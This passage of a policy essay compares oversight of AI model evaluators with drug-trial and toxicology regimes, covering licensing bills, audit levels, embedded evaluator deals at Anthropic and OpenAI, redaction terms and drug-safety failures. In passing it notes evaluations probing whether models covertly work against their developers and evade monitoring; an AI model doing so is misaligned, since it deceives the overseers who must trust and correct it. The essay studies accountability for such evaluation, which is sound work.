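| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Up to five verification organizations, in a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | No |
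| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers | No agency named | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal discussion draft, June 2026) | Verification organizations for frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The draft provides for audits twice a year |
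| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress, July 2026) | Verification organizations | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year, for very large frontier developers |

Under GLP, a company needs safety studies to sell its product, and a government authority inspects the laboratory that produces them. California and Illinois have each adopted half of this system. California will decide who is qualified to evaluate AI but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires large developers to undergo an audit but doesn't name an agency to approve the auditors. If Illinois developers can choose any auditor who appears competent, the quality of the audits will depend heavily on how strictly "competent" is interpreted.

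Connecticut instead offers an incentive by letting a company that passes verification use this as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This could attract careful companies, but also ones that mainly want protection from lawsuits, so the state will need to look closely at what its five organizations approve. An Ohio bill would create another voluntary license, which the state could revoke if the holder's methods became obsolete. Virginia has only commissioned a study.

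The federal draft could create a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that licenses evaluators shouldn't conduct evaluations, and CAISI already conducts them. An agency that competes or works with the organizations it licenses could find it awkward to discipline them. The draft would also override some state laws and protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This immunity might encourage evaluators to report bad news about a powerful company, but it would also protect careless evaluators.

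Developers also release models much more often than inspectors visit laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. At that rate, a developer could release six models between annual audits under the Illinois law and about fifteen between inspections on the German schedule. It makes more sense to inspect an evaluator's general practice every year or two, as GLP authorities do with laboratories, and require a separate evaluation of each important model.

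### What evaluators would have to demonstrate

The value of a license depends on the standard a laboratory must meet to get it. One candidate is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access to the model and its openness about results. Kalkar and colleagues take a rule from 2025 guidance by Conrad Stosz and colleagues that bars people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family own shares in the developer. An inspector could check this fairly easily. Access is harder to check because it depends on the developer. A toxicology laboratory already has the substance it is testing, while an AI evaluator may have to ask the company whose model it is evaluating for more time or information.

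Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the developer is:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this as the minimum for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more access to internal information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
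- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Grading audits this way is useful because it discourages readers from assuming that all audits are equally thorough. A developer could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit when the auditors had done little more than read its documents, but the announcement would be less misleading if it had to give the level. AAL-4 also looks extremely demanding compared with inspections in the older fields. GLP inspectors can examine the raw data and interview the staff, but they can still be deceived, as the swapped samples at Semler show.

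Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. They recommend policing the auditors through an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the nonprofit board that oversees American accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that conduct AI evaluations, so they know the practical difficulties well. But their employers could gain from a larger market for audits.

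Kalkar and colleagues focus more on whether individual evaluators are competent. They propose a professional certificate, which evaluators would have to renew periodically, and proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. An accredited body would give evaluators problems with known answers, sometimes hidden among their ordinary work so they wouldn't know which cases were tests. They write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

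In a simple proficiency test, an examiner could hide 20 transcripts with known faults among several hundred real ones and pass evaluators who find at least 16. An evaluator with a 90 percent chance of finding each fault would pass about 96 percent of the time, while one with a 60 percent chance would pass only about 5 percent of the time. Such a test is a better basis for a license than a training certificate, at least for work that resembles the test.

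Kalkar and colleagues treat method validity as a separate requirement, because an evaluator can run a hacking test perfectly and still learn little if the model saw the solutions during training. Research bodies would test the methods and publish the evidence. Evaluators would justify their choice of method for each question, and the licensing body would decide whether that justification was adequate. If no reliable method existed, the evaluator would have to disclose this.

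This requirement goes further than GLP inspection, which leaves the choice of method to the test guidelines. It is also the hardest to meet. An examiner can plant a fault in a transcript, but nobody can ethically let a model attack a real hospital to see whether a hacking test predicted the attack. A reasonable start would be to check whether test scores predict performance on longer, more realistic tasks in an isolated system.

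After licensing an organization, the oversight body would review a random selection of its evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew a credible complaint. This should catch more problems than random audits alone. If an evaluation's conclusions were unsupported, the organization would have to pay for more testing, and after serious or repeated failures it would get no new assignments. Each license would cover particular kinds of work, so an organization licensed to evaluate classroom tutoring software couldn't use that license to assess hacking capabilities.

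Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise a developer could withhold the most worrying information and still pass. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and argue strongly that evaluators should serve ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers. That would bring evaluators more work, but the certification and validity proposals make sense whichever customers evaluators prioritize.

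### Accepting an AI evaluation from another country

As in toxicology, mutual acceptance of AI evaluations would require countries to agree on test methods, on rules for conducting and recording an evaluation, and on how to inspect evaluators. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a start on the rules, at least for automated evaluations. Agreement on test methods is further off. OECD has more than 160 agreed test guidelines, many of which have changed little in decades, whereas an AI test can become useless in a year because models score nearly 100 percent on it.

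Countries could agree on how to validate and retire tests instead of agreeing on a permanent list of them. For each kind of test, the agreement could specify the evidence required to show that the test measures the intended ability, the score at which the test becomes too easy, and how to check whether a model was trained on the questions. Evaluators could then replace the questions without renegotiating the agreement.

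Meeting the third condition depends more on institutions than on science. Each country would have to name an authority to inspect evaluators and let inspectors from other countries watch it work. Ten years between these visits would be far too long for AI, and two years might be more suitable. The OECD's staged entry would suit countries with little expertise, which could accept results from established authorities while training their own inspectors. Even American states will face a similar problem when an evaluator designated in California wants to work in Connecticut.

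An AI evaluation report would also need to identify the exact version of the model tested, preferably with a hash of its files. Checking a product's identity is easier in chemistry. A regulator in Japan can buy a pesticide and analyze it, but may have no way to tell whether the model on sale there is the one an American evaluator tested. The report would also have to describe the safeguards and surrounding software, since Kalkar and colleagues warn that findings from one setting, group of users or country shouldn't automatically apply to another.

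That warning is compatible with mutual acceptance if governments keep the OECD's narrow meaning of "acceptance". A second country would accept that the model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks under the recorded conditions. It could still conclude that the model was too dangerous for its own power grid, or ask for extra tests in its own language.

Governments would probably find the details behind a score hardest to share. A foreign regulator may need to see the transcripts to trust the score, but some are too hazardous to share freely. Countries might therefore start with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model gives reliable medical information, and later add the more sensitive ones among close allies.

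The savings from mutual acceptance would also be different for AI evaluations. Rerunning an automated test can be cheap and harms no animals, so a second country has less reason to avoid it, and a repeat by a different evaluator can help catch errors or fraud. Mutual acceptance would be most valuable for evaluations that need scarce experts, or that need deep access to an unreleased model, since each additional group with such access makes a leak more likely.

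## Testing for a client who pays

Even a laboratory that passes every inspection depends on the sponsors who choose it, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. Regulators have mostly allowed this arrangement to continue. They limit the damage with rules on who is responsible for a study and which results must be reported to the government.

### What the contract transfers

Under FDA's rules for drug trials, a sponsor can transfer any or all of its obligations to a CRO, but only in writing. The sponsor keeps every obligation that the document doesn't mention. If a contract covers site visits and the trial database but omits reports of side effects, the sponsor still has to send those reports to FDA, even if the CRO's staff are the first to hear of a death. A CRO that takes on an obligation and neglects it can face the same regulatory action as a sponsor. Under good clinical practice, the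 sponsor also keeps ultimate responsibility for the trial, whatever it transfers.

The contract usually also settles who owns the data and who may publish. CROs normally agree that the sponsor owns the data and that they will keep it confidential, so a contractor that finds a drug useless can't simply announce it. University researchers have more bargaining power, at least in their stated policies. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) reports a survey of research administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85 percent said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 41 percent would let it forbid researchers to share data with outsiders after the trial.

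Sponsors can't use confidentiality to keep required information from the regulator. During an American drug trial, the sponsor has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. An application for approval must include unfavorable studies as well as favorable ones. Under a 2007 law, sponsors of many trials must also post summary results on a public register, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Some sponsors post late or not at all, but a contractor's confidentiality clause doesn't excuse them.

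### The size of the contractors

*Commercializing Clinical Trials* (Shuchman, 2007) put the revenue of clinical CROs at about $7 billion in 2001 and an estimated $17.8 billion in 2007. More recent estimates vary widely depending on what the analyst counts as contract research, so company accounts are a better guide. For 2024, IQVIA reported revenue of about $8.5 billion from its research division, and ICON reported about $8.3 billion in total. Together, these figures nearly equal Shuchman's 2007 estimate for the whole industry, without adjusting for inflation. The market became more concentrated in 2021, when ICON bought PRA Health Sciences for about $12 billion and Thermo Fisher bought PPD for $17.4 billion.

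A CRO with many clients can risk annoying one of them. If it has 200 equally important sponsors and loses one over an unwelcome finding, its revenue falls by 0.5 percent. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator with four such clients would lose about a quarter of its work if one left, and would struggle to find a replacement.

### Ketek and study 3014

Ketek was an antibiotic that Aventis, now part of Sanofi, wanted to sell in the United States. The FDA was worried about liver damage and asked for a larger safety study. This study, called study 3014, enrolled about 24,000 patients through more than 1,800 doctors. Aventis hired PPD to run much of it, including the monitoring.

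Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400 patients, the most of any site. Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored the site for PPD, visited in early 2002. She later told a congressional subcommittee that the doctor had enrolled over 1 percent of the town's adults, that no patient had dropped out, and that consent forms showed signs of tampering. Cisneros sent her findings to PPD's head of quality assurance, copied Aventis, and phoned the ethics board that oversaw the site. She didn't report them to FDA, and the usual chain of reporting didn't call for her to.

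Aventis submitted the study to FDA that year without mentioning any suspicion of fraud. The company later said it had looked into the problems but hadn't recognized them as fraud, while Cisneros testified that both PPD and Aventis knew. FDA found out in October 2002, when its own inspectors visited the site. Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison.

David Ross, who had reviewed the drug at FDA, described in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007) how the agency presented study 3014 to its advisory committee in January 2003 without disclosing the fraud. The committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. FDA later set the study aside and approved Ketek in April 2004, relying partly on safety reports from countries where the drug was already on sale. After reports of severe liver injuries, the agency withdrew two of Ketek's three approved uses in February 2007. That October, it sent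 Sanofi-Aventis a warning letter about the monitoring of study 3014.

The Gadsden patients made up less than 2 percent of the total, so their data alone could hardly have hidden a common side effect. FDA gave up on the study because it also found serious problems at other sites. The monitor had done her job well, but her warning went to two companies that both wanted the study finished. FDA's rules require a sponsor to notify the agency when it removes a doctor for breaking the rules of a trial, but a sponsor that kept a suspect doctor had no equally clear duty to report. In 2010 FDA proposed requiring sponsors to report suspected falsification within 45 days.

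### Sponsorship and favorable results

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) looked for a more ordinary effect of sponsorship than fraud. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Industry studies relative to others | 95 percent confidence interval |
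|---|---|---|
| Favorable result on effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favorable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favorable result on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies found a treatment effective, about 64 in every 100 industry-funded studies would. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

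The industry studies did somewhat better than the others on blinding and about as well on the other standard checks for bias, so careless work doesn't explain their more favorable results. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss. For instance, a company might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. But companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. The review can't show how much each explanation contributes, and it didn't compare trials run by CROs with trials that companies ran themselves.

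In AI evaluation, the risk equivalent to a weak comparison lies in the agreement about which models, periods and questions an evaluator may examine.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, the leading AI developers began to accept embedded evaluators, third parties whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research tried this arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site, and OpenAI's devices never left the building.

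In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, AI executives signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation as one of four measures. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the one-page accord didn't say how to conduct it.

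Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years, but that figure doesn't show what Anthropic will pay for any evaluation. The agreement is non-exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers' models too.

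The METR agreement followed on October 15, and its terms are much more specific. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

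Anthropic has set up three tiers for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16:

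- Apollo Research has six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans a separate assessment of how well OpenAI's monitoring detects such behavior.
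- Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that it will also publish what it learns.

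Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the choice of organizations credible but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. CROs do similar work. Sponsors often hire them to help improve a product, and their findings can be very useful, but nobody would treat those findings as an outside assessment of the product's safety.

### Publication terms

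The clearest differences between these arrangements are in what the evaluator can publish.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can publish | The developer's control | Discussing redactions in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Can redact sensitive information | Evaluators couldn't disclose redactions independently |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | A review of a narrow topic | Must approve publication | Approval covers the whole text |
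| Anthropic, middle tier | Findings, without prior approval | Can require redactions | Evaluators can dispute them |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Assessments of risks, incidents and company practices | Can redact only narrow, predefined categories | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Can redact confidential information, including supporting evidence | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

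An evaluator's right to discuss redactions is valuable. Suppose an evaluator tests four safeguards and finds that one fails, and the developer removes that section as a trade secret. Readers of the edited report see only three successes. If the evaluator can say that a redaction removed evidence about a fourth safeguard and changed the overall impression, readers at least know not to rely too heavily on the three successes. METR and Redwood lacked this right in the pilot, though they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

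Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule would prevent some misunderstandings and unfair rumors, but it would also make it harder to use informal warnings like the one Cisneros gave about Gadsden.

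### Comparison with a CRO contract

Drug sponsors choose their CROs, and so far AI developers choose their evaluators too. But government inspectors can visit the laboratories and contractors that drug companies choose among, while laws to license AI evaluators are only beginning to take effect. This makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a developer's choice of a weak or friendly evaluator.

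A CRO depends on its clients' fees. Accenture is in the same position, since Anthropic pays it directly. The two companies also have other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, so an unfavorable evaluation could hurt Accenture's sales outside safety testing. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. Such gifts can be large, as with OpenAI's roughly $400,000 of computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

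The precedent fits worst on access. A toxicology laboratory needs only the chemical, but an embedded evaluator needs the developer's permission every day for access to systems, documents and conversations. OpenAI and Apollo agree on which models, periods and questions Apollo will examine, and OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. METR has more freedom to set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing at OpenAI, but OpenAI still had to agree to the run and the access.

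AI evaluators can publish considerably more than most CROs, and the best of their agreements are already better than the CRO model in this respect. A CRO typically publishes nothing without the sponsor's consent, while METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic even if the company objects.

AI evaluation has weaker rules than drug testing about who must receive bad news. A drug sponsor must send its studies, including the confidential parts, to a regulator. In the OpenAI pilot, OpenAI received the full report and the public received a summary, but no regulator received the full report as a matter of course. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law's definition excludes deceptive behavior that an evaluation was designed to bring out, so an alarming test result needn't count as an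 incident. A pesticide company can keep a formula secret from its competitors because a government toxicologist can still read the whole file. When no regulator can read the full AI evaluation, any redaction hides the evidence from everyone except the company and its evaluator.

### Objections to the new arrangements

Evaluators and researchers set out what they wanted before most of these terms existed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, has five conditions:

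1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Developers shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to a company's board, and any redaction process should have a time limit.
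4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Access should match that of the company's own senior risk assessors, with candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 200 people had signed by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories run or work for evaluators and would benefit from better access, although they signed in a personal capacity. Accenture looks like a poor choice by the letter's standard, because its business group with Anthropic is surely significant commercial business. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the conditions. The main exception is model architecture, which the letter doesn't exempt, although it does exempt customers' data.

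OpenAI's agreements attracted the sharpest criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager would probably hesitate to approach them. Government inspectors under good laboratory practice also interview staff, and those interviews would be of little use if the laboratory could choose whom they interviewed.

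Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired along with two other safety employees, said the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, so he knew the subject well, but he also had reason to be angry. Mowshowitz, who had no such grievance, also concluded that the terms fell short of the September promise, though he welcomed the program as better than nothing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, arguing that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's factual point about scope is easy to verify because OpenAI wrote in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed.

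A more general objection is that such evaluations mainly serve the developers, who can associate their safety work with a credible organization. OpenAI has already cited its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The evaluators, in turn, need the developers to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

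METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The report still contained plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, and METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing these influences, but a less candid evaluator could make the same compromises without telling anyone.

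### The developers' replies

The developers mainly argue that an embedded evaluator could learn how a company trains its models and take that confidential knowledge to a rival. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express describes two safeguards under discussion: having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

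The concern is reasonable, but both safeguards have drawbacks. Employees will speak less freely with a colleague watching. The second safeguard would make evaluators even more dependent on a single client and stop them from comparing one company's practices with another's. If the rule applied to individuals instead of organizations, METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, with much less damage to its independence.

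Anthropic disputed that it generally seeks control over publication. It said that it leaves methods, conclusions and reports to evaluators it already knows, but keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they understand its models and have a working relationship with it. A new evaluator may well misread a complicated system, and a developer should be able to point this out, but it could do so without a veto by publishing a reply alongside the report. OpenAI said that it asks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. It also agreed not to demand redactions from Apollo just because a finding is unfavorable. That promise is valuable, but a developer can often find another reason to redact an unfavorable finding, since details of how a model was trained can be both trade secrets and the explanation for its misbehavior.

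OpenAI also says that it expects to deepen access over time, and assessors can ask to interview employees outside the approved list. It says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and Anthropic has said that none exist for access or reporting. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions two months before OpenAI signed, and the lack of more detailed standards didn't prevent Anthropic from giving METR broader access in October. OpenAI's pilot may still improve, which would be easier to believe if the company gave dates for adding internal messages and unrestricted interviews.

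### Who else could pay

Anthropic itself doesn't think direct payment is a good permanent solution. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company wants long-term funding to come from the state or pooled funds, as it proposed in June.

Philanthropy already supports some of the work. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which gives it more freedom to publish findings that developers dislike. But donors can have their own opinions and interests, and they can stop giving. Even if METR took no money from OpenAI, it would still depend on OpenAI for access.

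In a pooled system, every developer would pay into a common fund for evaluations, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing. An evaluator's income would then no longer depend on satisfying the company it evaluates, but only if someone other than that company chose the evaluator. If developers picked their own evaluators from a list, evaluators would still compete to please them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on audits of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's environmental regulator. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was often higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and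 paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other staff rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking at once, so it doesn't show what pooled payment would achieve alone. Measuring chimney smoke is also much simpler than assessing a model. Still, the experiment is better evidence for changing who pays than anything yet available from AI. A fund could copy all three measures by assigning an evaluator from a qualified group, paying the same fee whatever the findings, and hiring a second evaluator to repeat a few of the tests.

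Public funding could also involve a government with legal powers. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to let them in. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, charges them fees and assigns the examiners itself. A similar agency for AI could demand access, receive the unredacted report and require a developer to respond to it.

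Taxpayers could fund such an agency instead, which would end its reliance on industry fees but let politicians control its budget. The agency would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries, as METR does, usually under stricter limits on pay. A fee on developers could support higher salaries, provided the law fixed the fee in advance and developers couldn't reduce it after a bad report.

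## Hazards that approved drug and chemical tests missed

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can follow every rule and still miss a hazard that the test cannot detect. Drug and chemical regulators have learned this mostly from injuries to patients and volunteers. But their standard tests also catch many hazards, and knowing how many helps in judging the failures.

### How often animals foreshadow human harm

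*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) describes a survey of 12 drug companies. The companies reported 221 toxic effects from 150 drugs. These effects had appeared in people during the drugs' development and were serious enough to stop the drug, limit its dose, require monitoring of its level in the blood or restrict who could take it. Company toxicologists then checked whether the drug had harmed the same organ in animals.

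Animals had shown a corresponding effect in 71 percent of cases. Non-rodents, mainly dogs, showed one in 63 percent and rodents, mainly rats, in 43 percent. Many of the effects appeared in both groups, and only 7 percent appeared in rodents alone.

The results varied a lot by organ. Animal studies predicted 10 of 11 effects on the blood, 35 of 41 on the gut and 29 of 36 on the heart and circulation, but only 17 of 31 on the liver and 5 of 14 on the skin. Liver and skin problems were among those that most often ended a drug's development. The studies missed skin effects partly because companies rarely included tests for allergic reactions in their standard animal studies.

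Larger doses or somewhat longer studies would probably not have caught most of the missed effects. About 90 percent of the animal studies that missed an effect used doses high enough to cause some toxicity, and in 73 percent of the missed cases a company had dosed animals for two months or more. When animals did show the effect, it appeared within a month 94 percent of the time.

The 71 percent figure is generous in that any disturbance of the same organ system could count as a match, so diarrhea in a dog might count as a warning of nausea in people. The survey also started from drugs that had harmed people, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a test that flagged every drug as harmful would have scored 100 percent. The lack of a false-alarm rate undermines some of the criticism of animal tests too, including the description in *Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of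 New Medicines* of the results for some organs as little better than the spin of a coin. A coin would flag half the harmless drugs, and the survey doesn't show how many of those the animal tests flagged.

The IQ Consortium, an industry group, counted false alarms in an analysis of 182 drugs. According to *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 reply in a dispute over animal models, the animal tests detected 48 percent of the harms that later appeared in people and were negative for 84 percent of the harms that didn't. When the animals showed no harm, people showed none 86 percent of the time.

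Together, these figures imply that only about 20 percent of the possible harms appeared in people. Always predicting safety, without any animal data, would therefore have been right about 80 percent of the time, and a clean animal result raised this only to 86 percent. A bad result was more informative, raising the chance of human harm from about 20 percent to 43 percent.

Liu and Fan (2026), two Johnson & Johnson scientists, reached a similar conclusion with far more data. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* compared animal and human records for 7,565 drugs using likelihood ratios, which measure how much a test result should change the odds of harm. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio above 10 is strong evidence. For conventional small-molecule drugs, a shortage of certain white blood cells in animals multiplied the odds of the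 same problem in people by about 16. The vague label "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage) multiplied the odds by only 2.2 across all drugs. For most harms, not seeing the effect in animals barely changed the odds. Some of this may be due to the records, which often don't show whether anyone looked for a harm that isn't listed. Liu and Fan acknowledge that their counts of true negatives are estimates.

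Animal tests also raise many false alarms about cancer. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, includes an analysis of 287 drug ingredients tested in rodents. Of these, 161 caused cancer in the animals, but only about 20 percent of the 161 counted as carcinogenic in humans.

Animal tests often miss rare harms. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews of drugs that companies withdrew from sale. Animal data had pointed to only 4 of 24 harms in one review and 6 of 114 in the other. Many such reactions affect very few patients and don't obviously depend on the dose. If a drug harms one animal in 1,000, a group of 20 rats has only a 2 percent chance of including at least one affected rat. The four failures below were different because the drugs harmed a large share of the people exposed or caused harm through a mechanism that researchers could have measured.

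### Terfenadine and an effect nobody had to measure

In 1985, the FDA approved terfenadine (Seldane), a hay fever drug that was popular because it didn't make people drowsy. In 1990, doctors described a 39-year-old woman who had fainted repeatedly while taking it with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug. Her heart had gone into torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that can kill.

After each beat, the heart muscle has to recover electrically before it can beat properly again. An electrocardiogram shows this recovery as part of the QT interval. Terfenadine blocks a potassium channel that drives the recovery, which lengthens the QT interval and can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. Most patients were safe because an enzyme in the gut and liver converts nearly all the terfenadine into another substance, fexofenadine, before it reaches the heart. Ketoconazole and the common antibiotic erythromycin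 both block this enzyme.

In the early 1980s, standard tests did not require the maker of a hay fever drug to measure the QT interval or to test the drug alongside a substance that blocked its breakdown. Olson and colleagues list drug combinations among the basic differences between animal studies and medicine, because patients frequently take other drugs and laboratory animals never do. Tests in dogs could probably have revealed the heart effect if someone had looked for it. Researchers found published dog data for seven of nine non-cardiac drugs known to lengthen the QT interval in people, and six of the seven also lengthened it in dogs.

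The protocol was mostly at fault here. Cardiologists had known for decades that some heart drugs could cause this rhythm, but the standard tests for other drugs didn't reflect that knowledge. The interaction with ketoconazole was harder to foresee.

FDA added a prominent warning to terfenadine in 1992, and the drug left the American market in 1998, by which time patients could take fexofenadine instead. European regulators published advice on testing non-cardiac drugs for QT effects in 1997. In 2005, 15 years after the woman's case and 20 years after the drug's approval, ICH, the council behind the GCP guideline, adopted S7B for laboratory and animal tests and E14 for tests in people.

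A company that relied only on the new potassium channel test could reject a useful drug. Verapamil, an old and widely used heart drug, blocks the potassium channel but rarely causes torsades, because it also affects other channels.

### TGN1412 and a misleading species

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero developed to treat autoimmune disease and leukemia. It attached to CD28, a molecule on immune cells called T cells, and activated them without the additional signal they normally need. In animals, it mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

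On March 13, 2006, the CRO Parexel began a first-in-human trial of an anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody in rented space at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the hospital doctors who later treated the volunteers, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Eight healthy men received infusions 10 minutes apart, six of the drug and two of salt water. The earliest headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, so even if the first man treated had been the first to fall ill, the staff would already have started six of the eight infusions.

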